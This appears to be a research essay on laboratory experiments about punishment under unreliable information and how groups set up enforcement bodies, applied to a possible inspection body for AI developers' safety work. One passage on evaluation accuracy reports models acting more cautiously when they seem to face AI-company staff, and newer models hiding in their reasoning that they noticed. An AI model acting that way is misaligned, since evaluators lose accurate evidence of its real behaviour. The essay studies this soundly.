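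| Signal accuracy (λ) | Points for a report of zero | Cost of those points to the target | Loss per developer from wrongful punishment | Gain from cooperation that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 13.6 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 5.1 | 15.3 | 1.1 | 10.9 |
| 0.8 | 5.8 | 17.4 | 2.6 | 9.4 |
| 0.7 | 6.8 | 20.3 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.6 | 8.1 | 24.3 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 10.1 | 30.2 | 11.1 | 0.9 |

At λ = 0.5 the developers lose almost all the gains from cooperating. Below about 0.48 they would be better off with no safety work and no punishment. Better information reduces the losses most where information is worst. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.6 gains each developer 4 units, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 gains just over 1.

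Punishing only the member with the lowest report doesn't help. Nicklisch and colleagues analyzed several such rules and found that the expected cost of disciplining a fully cooperative group was the same.

Members may also be unable to assign enough punishment to deter. In the experiment, each member had 3 units to spend on punishment, so a group of five could assign at most 15 points in a round. If one of the five contributed nothing at λ = 0.5, deterrence would require 18.4 points of punishment on average, most of it for the four who had done nothing wrong. A group of five could therefore enforce contributions of 16 but not of 20. A real inspection body would run into limits in the same way, though they would be different ones, such as the size of the fines its members had agreed to.

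The loss of 11.1 units assumes that punishment destroys wealth, which suits a laboratory better than an industry. A fine only moves money, so if an inspection body passed each fine on to the other members, the only loss would be the cost of imposing it, which is 2.8 units per member at λ = 0.5. Suspending a model, however, does destroy value. Even with fines, a careful developer would take on considerable risk. At λ = 0.5 it would be wrongly fined in every second round, by 16.6 units on average, while at λ = 0.9 it would be fined in one round out of ten, by 8.4 units. A company that dislikes uncertainty might refuse to join at λ = 0.5 but agree at λ = 0.9.

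The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. If an inspector never accuses a careful developer but overlooks half of the careless ones, doubling the penalty from 13.6 to 27.2 units restores deterrence. The developers keep all 12 units that cooperation is worth, because the inspector never punishes careful developers. If the inspector instead catches every careless developer but also accuses half of the careful ones, the penalty must again be 27.2 units, but each developer loses about 18 units to wrongful punishment, more than cooperation is worth. An inspector that accuses only on strong evidence is therefore much more attractive to careful developers than one that makes both kinds of error equally often.

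That argument assumes that large penalties can make up for a low chance of getting caught, but people may not respond that way. Baumann and Friehe, in *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, ran an experiment in which some participants could take money from others and a third party could punish them. Those tempted to take money focused on how likely punishment was, not on how severe it would be. Sousa (2010) similarly found that sanctions didn't raise contributions to a common pot when free riders were unlikely to be punished. A company with lawyers and a finance department probably weighs the size of a fine more carefully than a student does, but an inspector that missed half of all carelessness would be relying on companies to do so.

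### Experiments with unreliable reports

The formula assumes that punishers have accurate information. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni tested how people punish when their information may be wrong. They had 192 participants, mostly students in Bonn, play in fixed groups of four for ten rounds. Each round, players received 20 units and chose how many to contribute. Every unit contributed earned each group member 0.4 units. Players then saw a report of each other member's contribution, which was accurate with a probability of 1, 0.9 or 0.5, and could spend 1 unit to take away 3 from another player. In a fourth version, reports were accurate with a probability of 0.5 but players could not punish. Each version had 12 groups.

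The researchers expected people to punish less when they might be hitting the wrong person, but participants punished more.

| Version | Share of opportunities in which players punished | Average contribution | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment, λ = 1 | 12.8% | 16.8 | 36.7 |
| Punishment, λ = 0.9 | 17.5% | 16.4 | 35.5 |
| Punishment, λ = 0.5 | 25.2% | 11.3 | 31.2 |
| No punishment, λ = 0.5 | – | 8.8 | 35.3 |

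Earnings include an extra 10 units that each player received every round. Full cooperation without punishment would have paid 42 units, and no cooperation 30. At λ = 0.5, groups that could punish realised only a tenth of the possible gain, while those that couldn't realised 44%, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.007). The groups that could punish could have done as well as the others by not punishing.

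At λ = 0.9, contributions were almost as high as with perfect reports, but punishment used up most of the benefit. In the last five rounds, groups with perfect reports realised 69% of the possible gain, while groups at λ = 0.9 realised 44%, which was not significantly more than groups without punishment. However, the difference between 69% and 44% is only weakly significant (*p* = 0.072), with 12 groups in each condition.

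People punished more on worse evidence partly because false reports make more players look like free riders. Once Grechenig and colleagues allow for how far each report differed from the punisher's own contribution, the overall difference between the versions disappears. Players did adjust to the poor information by punishing more lightly, with an average of 1.84 points per punishment at λ = 0.5 and 2.20 at λ = 1. But under the formula, deterrence on poor evidence takes heavier punishment. The players ended up punishing many cooperators and deterring few free riders.

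For each punishment point received, players who had contributed less than average raised their next contribution by about 0.7 units, while those who had contributed at least the average lowered theirs by nearly 0.5. There was no sign that people took wrongful punishment more calmly when they knew that reports were unreliable.

Ten rounds may be too few for punishment to raise net earnings, since groups often need time to settle into cooperation. Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, had 339 students in Sydney play 50 rounds in groups of three. Each player contributed either all 20 units or nothing, and a full contribution earned every member 10. In half of the groups, each contribution had a 10% chance of appearing on the public record as no contribution. A failure to contribute was always recorded correctly, so errors could only harm cooperators.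 In some groups, players couldn't punish each other. In others, each unit a player spent on punishment took 3 units from the victim, and in the rest it took 6, with no limit on the victim's losses.

| Punishment | Average contribution, accurate records | Average earnings, accurate records | Average contribution, 10% error | Average earnings, 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
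| 3 units for 1 | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| 6 units for 1 | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

With accurate records, stronger punishment led to more cooperation and higher earnings. With the 10% error, ordinary punishment raised contributions but left players with 19.1 units a round, less than the 20 they would have had if everyone had kept their money. Groups with the error kept punishing throughout the 50 rounds, so the problem persisted. Strong punishment raised contributions to 16, but its costs cancelled most of the benefit, and earnings were statistically indistinguishable from those of groups that couldn't punish.

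The evidence that ordinary punishment made people poorer than no punishment is weaker than the table suggests. A regression on all the data supports the claim, but the difference between group averages is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.319). A safer conclusion is that a 10% error rate wiped out the benefits of ordinary punishment.

In this experiment, players could see their own public record, so a contributor who was punished after a false report could tell that the others had made an honest mistake. Such players still became less likely to contribute, but the effect was smaller than for contributors who were punished despite a correct record. In the experiment by Grechenig and colleagues, players never learned what the others had seen. An inspection body might therefore prevent some resentment, as well as some errors, by showing developers its findings and letting them object before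 anyone acts on them.

Unlike AI developers, the participants also couldn't talk to each other and didn't know which of the others had punished them. Nor could they build up a reputation, because in both experiments the order of players on the screen changed every round. In the experiment by Grechenig and colleagues, each player received separate reports, so two players could get contradictory reports about the same person. If the three observers of a player had been able to compare reports at λ = 0.5, two matching reports would have been true about 93% of the time. Developers can compare what they know, but this would help them less, because they all tend to read the same system card and share its errors.

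Groups may also be able to punish more sensibly without handing the job to an outsider. In *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019), group members decided by majority vote whether to punish someone. Voting led to more cooperation and higher earnings than individual punishment did, whether or not the records were accurate, mainly because it reduced punishment of cooperators. This is a problem for premise 2 because it suggests that part of the trouble is uncoordinated punishment, which developers could fix among themselves without seeing each other any better.

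### Buying better information

*Trigger-Happy or Precisionist?* (Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni, 2019) let participants pay for more accurate reports, which the experiments above did not allow. In Hamburg, 240 participants played for 20 rounds in groups of four, with reports that were accurate 50% of the time. Before contributing, each player could raise the accuracy of the reports they would receive to 75% or 100%. Each of the two steps cost 0.2 units in some groups and 1 unit in others. In half of the groups, everyone could see who had paid.

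A majority were willing to pay a modest price for more accurate information, and fewer paid when the price was higher. Almost everyone bought either complete accuracy or nothing. Most of those who paid went on to punish free riders, while those who bought nothing seldom punished anyone, and the groups became substantially more efficient. So in the earlier experiments, where people couldn't get better information, their readiness to punish on poor evidence didn't come from indifference to the truth.

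The formula helps explain why accuracy was worth buying. In this version of the game, deterring a player from contributing nothing takes 8.4 points at λ = 0.5 but only 4 at λ = 1. The full improvement in accuracy cost 0.4 or 2 units, so anyone who meant to enforce cooperation could save money by buying it. But one player's monitoring benefits the whole group, so players are tempted to let others pay. Where monitoring was visible, more of it was associated with less free riding, perhaps because it served as a warning. However, making monitoring visible didn't reliably increase it, and the researchers treat their findings on visibility as provisional.

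For AI developers, this makes the quality of inspection more important than who holds the power to punish. The deterrent punishment is the same whoever imposes it. In the worked example, five developers with reports at λ = 0.5 gain almost nothing by giving a central authority the right to fine them if it reads the same reports. If an auditor raised λ to 0.9, the gain from cooperation would grow by 10 units per developer, even if the developers still imposed the fines themselves. An auditor is therefore worth paying for mainly because it sees more than a rival can. The formula does not address whether people also prefer a central punisher when it sees no more than they do.

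### How accurate AI evaluations are

Nobody can yet measure λ for AI, because that would require comparing many evaluations with the truth about the models, which is what the evaluations are supposed to find out. Krywko notes that there isn't even a standard for what counts as a rigorous audit.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Access to documents may not make up for these limits. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors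 mainly need access to people.

AI models may also react to being inspected, a problem that brokerage inspectors don't have. In August 2026, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported an experiment that kept the tasks the same but changed who the model appeared to be talking to. When the person seemed to work for an AI company, models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length. The effects were small on average, but the behaviour has become harder to detect because newer models, unlike some older ones, no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person.

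Errors of this kind mostly make models look safer than they are. In the worked example's terms, they are closer to an inspector missing carelessness than to one wrongly accusing careful developers. Careful developers should therefore have less to fear from inspection, but also less to gain, since they could learn little from a rival's good result. A company can also report its own tests honestly and still make its models look safer than they are, if the models behave better when its own staff test them.

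Evaluators disagree about the remedy. Chiodo wants to observe models when they don't detect that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that checking random samples of ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they occur.

Accuracy also varies with the question. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems don't cheat on their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal of their own. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that evaluations are among the best available evidence about the safety of AI models, though he couldn't say whether they are sufficient at any given time.

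The safety dilemma is about whether developers take care, which may be easier to establish than whether their models are safe. An inspector with access to staff and records can find out whether a company ran the tests it had promised, how long it gave them and what it did about the failures, without predicting how a model will behave in the world. A body that fined companies for skipping agreed procedures could therefore probably work at a much higher λ than one that fined them for producing a dangerous model, and careful companies would have less to fear from it. However, a developer could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model.

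## When people hand punishment to a central authority

People may care who holds the power to punish, even if the punishment needed for deterrence is the same whoever holds it. Nicklisch and colleagues tested when people would give that power up. Participants could move between a central authority, mutual punishment and no punishment. The authority knew no more about them than they knew about one another, so their choices show how people value central punishment when it brings no advantage in information.

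### How the experiment worked

The 330 participants formed 30 populations of eleven. In each population, one person chosen at random was the authority for the whole session, and the other ten were citizens. Ten populations played with perfectly accurate reports (λ = 1), ten with λ = 0.9 and ten with λ = 0.5.

The game lasted 32 periods. At the start and after every fourth period, each citizen chose one of the three institutions, and moving cost nothing. The citizens of each institution then played the contribution game from the five-developer example among themselves. Citizens in the other two institutions got no share of what that group produced.

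Each citizen also received 3 units per period to pay for punishment points, which again cost 1 unit each and took 3 units from the target. When the authority assigned a point, the target's fellow citizens split the cost. The authority saw the same reports as the citizens and could assign as many points as they could together under mutual punishment, so the two systems differed only in who decided on punishment.

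The authority earned its citizens' average earnings before punishment, so it earned more when they contributed more, and punishing them cost it nothing. If it had fewer than two citizens, it earned a flat 20 units. Having more than two didn't raise its pay.

Before each choice, citizens saw how many people had chosen each institution, and what those people had contributed and earned on average in every earlier period. These averages were accurate even when reports about individuals were not. Citizens never learned what reports others had seen about them, or who had punished them.

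### What theory predicted and what citizens chose

In the 2015 version of their paper, Nicklisch and colleagues work out what purely selfish citizens would do. Under mutual punishment, nobody would punish, because punishing costs money and brings the punisher nothing. Nobody would contribute either, since there would be no punishment to fear. The authority doesn't pay for punishment, so its threats are credible. When λ is above 0.58, it also has enough points to make all ten citizens contribute everything. In the equilibrium the researchers focus on, all ten therefore choose the authority at λ = 1 and λ = 0.9.

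The prediction for λ = 0.5 is that the authority does best with only two citizens, because its pay depends on the average contribution and it can enforce full contributions only in a group of two. If others join, it can drive them out by spending its spare points on them, whatever their reports show. With four citizens, for example, it needs 8 of its 12 points to enforce contributions of 18, and it can use the other 4 to take 6 units each from two of the citizens, who would then have done better elsewhere.

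| Signal accuracy (λ) | Prediction for selfish citizens | Most popular institution over all 32 periods | Test against equal popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All ten choose the authority and contribute 20 | Mutual punishment | *p* = 0.196 |
| 0.9 | All ten choose the authority and contribute 20 | Central authority, by a small margin | *p* = 0.892 |
| 0.5 | Two choose the authority and contribute 20; eight go elsewhere and contribute nothing | No punishment | *p* = 0.003 |

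At first, about two thirds of citizens chose the institution without punishment at λ = 0.9, and more did so in the other two conditions. The authority attracted 21% of first choices at λ = 0.9, 13% at λ = 1 and 7% at λ = 0.5, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.027). Many citizens moved to one of the punishing institutions during the first three phases, each four periods long. After the first half of the experiment, the shares were fairly stable at λ = 1 and λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.9, the authority's share held steady, while mutual punishment kept gaining citizens from the institution without punishment.

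Accuracy affected these choices, since the split between the institutions differed significantly across the three conditions (*p* = 0.029). But the authority's lead at λ = 0.9 is almost no evidence of a preference, because if all three institutions had been equally popular, chance alone would have produced a split at least that uneven 89% of the time. Even the preference for mutual punishment at λ = 1 is not significant over the whole experiment, and is only borderline in the last phase (*p* = 0.051). At λ = 0.5, the no-punishment option's lead is significant overall but not in the last phase (*p* = 0.538).

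Nicklisch and colleagues hadn't expected the selfish prediction to hold, because people in earlier experiments had readily paid to punish free riders. In 2015 they wrote that they expected the authority to do well in both conditions with errors. In the 2016 version, which reports the same data, they expected it to win only at λ = 0.9 and expected the no-punishment option to win at λ = 0.5. The later expectations fit the results better, but the researchers already knew those results, so the better fit only weakly supports their theory.

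### Contributions and earnings

Citizens contributed and earned less as reports became less accurate. The earnings below include the 3 extra units, so a citizen would get 23 units a period if nobody contributed and 35 if everyone contributed fully and nobody punished.

| Institution | Contribution, λ = 1 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.5 | Earnings, λ = 1 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 26.1 | 25.5 | 25.4 |
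| Mutual punishment | 18.4 | 16.6 | 9.8 | 31.6 | 28.8 | 25.9 |
| Central authority | 14.4 | 14.8 | 9.0 | 29.2 | 27.9 | 25.7 |

With perfect reports, mutual punishment did significantly better than the authority on both measures. When reports contained errors, mutual punishment's lead was too small to distinguish from chance. The authority never had the higher average, even at λ = 0.9, where it was narrowly the most popular choice. At λ = 0.5, citizens under the authority contributed more than twice as much as citizens who couldn't be punished, but earned only 0.3 units more.

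These averages don't show how each institution would affect a random group of people, because the citizens chose their own institutions, and those who expected to contribute may have chosen differently from those who expected to free-ride. The averages also combine very different authorities, and the differences between them mattered a great deal.

### Why errors helped some authorities

At λ = 1 and λ = 0.9, citizens who could punish one another assigned substantially more punishment points to a low report than were needed to deter it, even though they were spending their own money. The authorities, who paid nothing to punish, stayed very close to the level needed.

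With perfect reports (λ = 1), excessive punishment did little harm to cooperators, who could avoid it by contributing. Full contributors received an average of only 0.05 points of punishment per period under mutual punishment and 0.03 under the authority. At λ = 0.9, contributing no longer guaranteed that they would avoid it, and some of the heavy punishment fell on people who had contributed everything. Citizens under mutual punishment also assigned more misguided punishment, to people whose reports looked good. As a result, the averages for full contributors rose to 0.48 under mutual punishment and 0.27 under the authority (*p* = 0.050 for the difference). The second figure is close to the 0.28 points that the deterrence formula gave for five careful developers at this accuracy, although the groups in the experiment varied in size.

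In a regression on 2,100 choices, more punishment of contributors under mutual punishment made citizens more likely to choose the authority next, and more of it under the authority made them more likely to choose mutual punishment. Punishment of free riders had no significant effect on the choice between the two. Of the citizens who left mutual punishment, 71% went to the authority at λ = 1 and 66% at λ = 0.9. At λ = 0.5, 58% of those who left went to the institution without punishment.

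Revenge explains little of this. Citizens who had been punished in one period were only very slightly more likely to punish well-reported citizens in the next, and the effect was no larger at λ = 0.9 than in the other conditions. The design made revenge difficult because nobody knew who had punished them.

Nicklisch and colleagues also tested how much the authority's conduct mattered. They called an authority "good" if it punished people with above-average reports less often than citizens in the same population did under mutual punishment. They classified authorities using the first seven phases, then looked at where citizens went in the eighth. Good authorities attracted more citizens than bad ones in all three conditions. When reports contained errors, a good authority was clearly the most popular institution. When reports were perfect, even populations with a good authority preferred mutual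 punishment, and good authorities steadily lost citizens in the second half. Bad authorities attracted few citizens at λ = 1 and λ = 0.9, and most of the time more than half of their citizens were new arrivals.

This is the paper's best-known result, but it is based on few observations. Only four of the ten populations at λ = 0.9 had a good authority. Across all 30 populations, the difference between good and bad authorities is not quite significant (*p* = 0.064). In a regression that uses the degree of restraint instead of two categories, the effect is strong at λ = 0.9 (*p* = 0.001), again with only ten populations, and not significant in the other two conditions. Other ways of identifying good authorities, including the one in the 2015 version, gave nearly the same results at λ = 0.9 but less stable results at λ = 0.5.

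At λ = 0.5, where information was very poor, neither institution punished in a way that could deter people. Authorities assigned far fewer points than deterrence required, and about as many to people with good reports as to people with bad ones. The budget rarely limited them, since fewer than 2% of their decisions used it up. They didn't behave like the calculating authority in the theory, so citizens had little reason to delegate punishment to them.

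Premise 5 is that developers can trust the body not to punish the careful. These results suggest that trust in the particular authority matters more than whether punishment is central. Pay also doesn't easily explain the good authorities' restraint, since it didn't rise with the number of citizens or fall when they punished someone by mistake. Populations got a restrained or a careless authority by chance, and developers considering an inspection body would want more than chance to rely on.

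### Authorities that members elect or empower

Electing the authority might select restrained people more reliably than a random draw. Hamman, Weber and Woon, in *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, gave an elected leader even more power than a punisher has. They put 216 people into groups of nine and gave each member 100 tokens per round. Contributed tokens were multiplied by 1.35 and split equally among the group, so a contributor got back 0.15 of each token. After five ordinary rounds, 16 of the 24 groups began each round by electing an "allocator", who decided how much each member contributed.

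An allocator who contributed nothing and made everyone else contribute 100 tokens could earn 220, compared with 135 when everybody contributed. But allocators required full contributions from all members in 73% of their decisions and exempted only themselves in 7%. Average contributions stayed above 85% of the tokens in these groups through the 15 guaranteed rounds with elections, but fell to about 1% in groups that decided individually and couldn't communicate.

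Hamman and colleagues attribute this mainly to whom the groups elected. Voters could see what each member had contributed on average in the opening rounds, and 10 of the 16 groups first elected their highest contributor. When the allocator was the group's lowest contributor, only 17% of decisions required everyone to contribute fully, compared with 78% for the highest contributors and 85% for those in between. Groups also removed allocators who exploited them. Allocators won the next election 93% of the time after requiring full contributions from everyone, but only 30% of the time after exempting only themselves.

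Elections protected the majority better than the minority. In one group, the allocator proposed that five members contribute nothing and the other four contribute everything, and the five kept this going for several rounds. Allocators who favoured a majority in this way won re-election 60% of the time. How much a majority gains from such an arrangement depends on the payoffs. In Hamman and colleagues' game, the favoured five earned 160 tokens each, compared with 135 under full contributions. In the five-developer example, three developers that exempted themselves and made the other two contribute would get 32.8 units each instead of 32, so they would gain almost nothing. The two contributors would drop to 12.8. A board elected by its members could therefore be fairly safe or quite dangerous for a small developer, depending on how much the majority loses when a few companies do less safety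 work.

These elections worked with accurate records, and the allocator set contributions directly, without having to catch or punish anyone. The experiment therefore tests whether people can choose a trustworthy authority, but not whether that authority could enforce care when it can observe it only imperfectly.

Elected punishers also seem to do well when reports are accurate. As Nicklisch and colleagues describe it, Ernst Fehr and Tony Williams let people choose between uncoordinated mutual punishment, coordinated mutual punishment and punishment by an elected leader. Central punishment led to high cooperation, and people elected leaders who refrained from punishing high contributors. In Bonn, by contrast, citizens with perfect reports preferred mutual punishment to an authority they hadn't elected and couldn't replace. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests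 that people are more willing to give up the power to punish if they can choose who gets it.

Members can also create an authority without an election. *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which people could transfer their power to punish to others in the group. Mutual punishment without transfers failed to overcome free riding, but groups that could transfer power sustained cooperation. Cooperators who didn't punish gave their power to people who were willing to punish on the group's behalf. Those people were themselves group members, but OpenAI would hardly give Anthropic the power to fine it, or vice versa, so developers would need an outsider to do the punishing.

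*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) found that most participants chose to pay a third party to punish rather than punish one another, provided that the third party also punished cooperators who didn't help pay for enforcement.

### Other ways to punish when individuals are hard to observe

Errors in the reports don't necessarily call for a separate authority, since majority votes also protected cooperators in Ambrus and Greiner's 2019 experiment. Nicklisch and colleagues' citizens could choose only between a single authority and uncoordinated punishment, so some who chose the authority might have preferred a vote.

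Another option is to punish the whole group instead of trying to identify the free rider. In *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (2023), Duell, Mengel and colleagues had groups of four play 50 rounds in which each member contributed either all 20 tokens or nothing. Reports about individuals were correct only 60% of the time, but everyone knew the exact total contributed. In one version, a group could commit in advance to a rule that took 20 tokens, including the cost of punishment, from every member if even one failed to contribute. A randomly chosen member's decision determined whether the rule applied.

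A member who holds back normally gains 10 tokens but loses 20 under the rule, so a selfish member does better by contributing as long as the other three do. Duell and colleagues found higher contributions and earnings with this option than with no punishment or with ordinary individual punishment. Earnings also held steady over time with this option but declined in the other two cases. Neither collective punishment without commitment nor commitment to individual punishment did as well. The researchers hadn't registered the experiment in advance.

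This approach avoids accusing the wrong person, but it punishes every careful member when one is careless. It also needs an accurate total, and nobody can measure the AI industry's total care that accurately. The public may notice a shortfall only after an accident. A harsh law passed after such an accident would work somewhat like Duell and colleagues' rule, since it would apply to careful and careless companies alike. But developers wouldn't have agreed to the law beforehand, and in the experiment that agreement was part of why collective punishment worked.

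### Whether the results carry over to AI developers

A common auditor's main attraction is that it sees more than rivals can. The laboratory authority had no such advantage, so in this respect the experiment understates the appeal of a central body. Citizens could not choose between an authority with good reports and mutual punishment with bad ones, but the earlier table allows a rough comparison. They earned 27.9 units under the authority with good reports (λ = 0.9) and 25.9 under mutual punishment with bad ones (λ = 0.5). The difference of 2 units is a sixth of the 12 units that full cooperation is worth.

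However, better information favours central punishment only if the authority keeps some of it private. If an inspector published everything it found, developers would be closer to λ = 1, where citizens preferred to do the punishing themselves. Developers would then have good reason to want a common inspector but little reason to let it impose fines. The case for central punishment is stronger when the evidence must stay confidential, because rivals can't respond properly to findings they aren't allowed to see.

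Cooperators in the laboratory could do nothing to avoid false reports. But if AI evaluations mostly err in the developer's favour, developers can avoid punishment by being careful, much as citizens could at λ = 1. The authority then loses the main advantage it had in the experiment.

Rivalry, however, may make AI developers more willing to delegate. A developer in a race may gain a great deal from a penalty that slows a careful competitor, whereas citizens in the Bonn experiment gained nothing by making each other poorer. If developers could punish one another directly, they would probably punish careful companies more than the Bonn participants punished cooperators. Earlier research had found little punishment of cooperators in Bonn, and Nicklisch and colleagues expect central punishment to be more attractive in places where punishing cooperators is common, perhaps even when people have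 perfect information. A neutral inspector would be most useful to companies that can't trust their rivals to punish fairly.

Real inspection bodies also have rules, appeals and procedures for choosing staff. The laboratory authority was an ordinary participant with unlimited discretion within its budget, and citizens couldn't replace it. Nicklisch and colleagues therefore think they may have underestimated how attractive central punishment is in modern societies. Hamman and colleagues' elections support this, at least where voters know the candidates' records.

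It is harder to judge how differently companies would behave from the participants, 94% of whom were students and who earned an average of €15.64 for about two hours. Mutual punishment did badly at λ = 0.9 partly because people punished more than they needed to. A company that has to justify each penalty to its lawyers and shareholders might punish less, which would weaken the case for an authority. Or it might refuse to spend anything on punishing others, as the selfish theory predicts, and developers would then need an authority more than the students did.

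Inequality probably makes a central body harder to set up. All citizens had the same resources, so none could dominate the others. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015) found that groups with unequal members tend to leave punishment to the strongest member without discussing it, even when that member loses by punishing. A leading AI developer might similarly pressure careless rivals on its own. It would need a common body less than the others would, and they might worry that it would control one.

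Citizens could also see how well each institution worked, because the screen showed them true averages. Developers have no comparable record for an AI inspection body, and even after several years they might not know whether it had prevented any harm. They are closer to the citizens at the start of the experiment, when 7% to 21% chose the authority. The later choices therefore probably overstate how many developers would sign up for an untested body.

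Joining an inspection body would be a harder decision for a developer than choosing the authority was for a citizen, who could leave within four periods and lose nothing. A developer that left would already have shown the inspectors its systems, and customers might suspect that it had something to hide. But easy exit also makes enforcement harder, because free riders can move after being punished. A body that was harder to leave would attract fewer volunteers but have more control over those that joined.

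The most important difference is who benefits from cooperation. In the experiment by Nicklisch and colleagues, citizens shared contributions only with others in the same institution, so anyone who avoided the authority also gave up what its citizens produced. An AI developer that stayed out would still benefit from the members' care, as the fifth developer does in the earlier example.

Hamman and colleagues tested this harder case in a second experiment. In every round, each of the nine members could either join the elected allocator's scheme or choose their own contribution, and everyone shared the proceeds whether or not they joined. In the six groups that couldn't communicate, few members joined, and contributions averaged 11.4% of the tokens. In another six groups, members could exchange messages for up to 90 seconds before each round, and contributions averaged 60%. In three of these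 groups, everyone contributed fully in most rounds.

Messages alone don't explain the difference. In the first experiment, groups that could talk but not delegate also began with high contributions, but these fell to about 13% by the twentieth round. The successful groups in the second experiment used messages to agree that the allocator would make everyone contribute everything if all of them joined, and would set the members' contributions to zero if anyone stayed out. A hold-out then had nothing to gain from the others' cooperation. When only five members of one group joined, the allocator carried out the threat.

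AI developers can talk to one another, so the 60% may be a better guide than the 11.4%. But the allocator in these groups only had to give up some tokens to carry out the threat. Developers that made the same agreement would have to be willing to abandon joint inspection, and perhaps some of their own safety work, if one rival refused to join.

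## Who would join an inspection body and who would pay for it

Premise 4 is that each developer does better inside the arrangement than outside it. In the five-developer example, this fails if four developers would go ahead without the fifth, but it can hold if they would refuse to. The premise therefore depends on how many members a body needs before they gain from it, and on whether they would really give up that gain because one rival stayed out.

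### The smallest coalition that benefits its members

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) models the founding of such a body as a three-stage game. First, each player announces whether it is willing to join. Then the willing players learn how many they are and vote on whether to set up the body, which requires unanimity. Finally, all players, including outsiders, decide how much to contribute. The body penalises any member that doesn't contribute everything it has, and the members split the body's running costs equally. The body has no power over outsiders, who still get a full share of what the members produce.

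Let *w* be what each player starts with, *a* what every player gets back from each unit that anyone contributes, *s* the number of members and *c* the total cost of running the body. If outsiders contribute nothing, a member ends with *a* × *s* × *w* − *c*/*s*. Without a body, selfish players contribute nothing and keep *w*. Members therefore gain only if

*a* × *s* × *w* − *c*/*s* > *w*.

For the five developers, *w* is 20 and *a* is 1.6 ÷ 5 = 0.32. *a* stays the same however many developers join, because each unit of safety work benefits all five. If the body costs nothing to run, the condition becomes 6.4 × *s* > 20, so the smallest coalition that benefits its members has four members. Running costs can raise that minimum. Four members gain only if the body costs less than 22.4 units in total, and five only if it costs less than 60.

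| Members | Each member's payoff if the body is free | If it costs 10 | If it costs 30 | Each hold-out's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 30 | 26 | – |
| 4 | 25.6 | 23.1 | 18.1 | 45.6 |
| 3 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 9.2 | 39.2 |

Suppose the body is free and all five developers are willing to join. Any one of them can expect the other four to go ahead without it, and would get 45.6 instead of 32 by withdrawing. If only four are willing, a developer that withdraws leaves three, who would lose by going ahead, so the body wouldn't form. The developer would get 20 instead of 25.6, so it stays. Kosfeld and colleagues show that a body of exactly the minimum size is the only outcome in which every player would be strictly worse off by changing its own choice. Each developer would prefer to be the one outside, and the model doesn't predict which one will be.

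All five developers may also join if each expects the others to reject a body with fewer members. It is always possible that no body forms, because a developer that expects another to vote no gains nothing by voting yes.

In the table, if inspection costs 10 units, selfish developers would form a body of four, and each member would get 23.1. If it costs 30, four members would lose by going ahead alone, so all five have to join, and each gets 26. Oddly, the four members would be better off with the more expensive inspector, because no developer could stay outside and benefit at their expense.

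Wrongful punishment has the same effect as a running cost. If penalties destroy wealth, as they do in the laboratory, errors at a signal accuracy of 0.7 cost each member 4.5 units. A body of four is then still just worth having (21.1 units against 20). At an accuracy of 0.6, errors cost each member 7.1 units, and the body has to include all five.

### Why people rejected smaller coalitions

Kosfeld and colleagues tested the model in Amsterdam with 88 participants, who played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. Each player received 20 points per round, and a body cost 2 points to run. In half of the groups, every contributed point returned 0.4 points to each player, so a body needed at least three members to be worth joining. In the other half, it returned 0.65 points, so two members were enough. To focus on how bodies form, the researchers removed the punishment stage and took the full contribution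 from every member. Another 76 people played without the option of forming a body.

Of the bodies that formed, 83% included all four players at a return of 0.4, and 68% did at 0.65. Players who were willing to join mostly voted against smaller bodies, whereas selfish players would have formed them with some players staying out.

| Players willing to join | Share of votes that set up the body (return of 0.4) | Share of votes that set up the body (return of 0.65) |
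|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 38% |
| 3 | 23% | 37% |
| 4 | 69% | 91% |

As a result, groups at a return of 0.4 had an inspection body in only 43% of rounds, though they got better at forming one with practice. Their average contribution was still 10.6 points, compared with 5.0 in groups that did not have the option to form one. At a return of 0.65, the averages were 14.1 and 12.4, which is not a significant difference (*p* = 0.48).

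The full bodies were intended, since players who offered to join put the chance that all four would do so at over 60% on average. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the rejections to a sense of fairness. In their model, some players dislike earning less than someone who contributes nothing, and they turn down a profitable body if this bothers them enough. A developer in a free body of four gains 5.6 units but ends 20 behind the hold-out, so it votes no if being behind bothers it more than giving up the 5.6 units. The model also predicts fewer rejections when contributions are more productive, because the gain from the body is then larger while the gap stays the same.

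However, these players lost little by rejecting a body of three. At a return of 0.4, each member would have earned about 23.3 points. In rounds without a body, players still contributed 4.2 points on average, which comes to earnings of about 22.5 points each. Voting no therefore lost them less than a point at a return of 0.4, and roughly five at 0.65. They also faced the same partners for 20 rounds, so they could recover the loss if a rejection persuaded the hold-out to join next time. A fairly weak sense of fairness could therefore explain the results.

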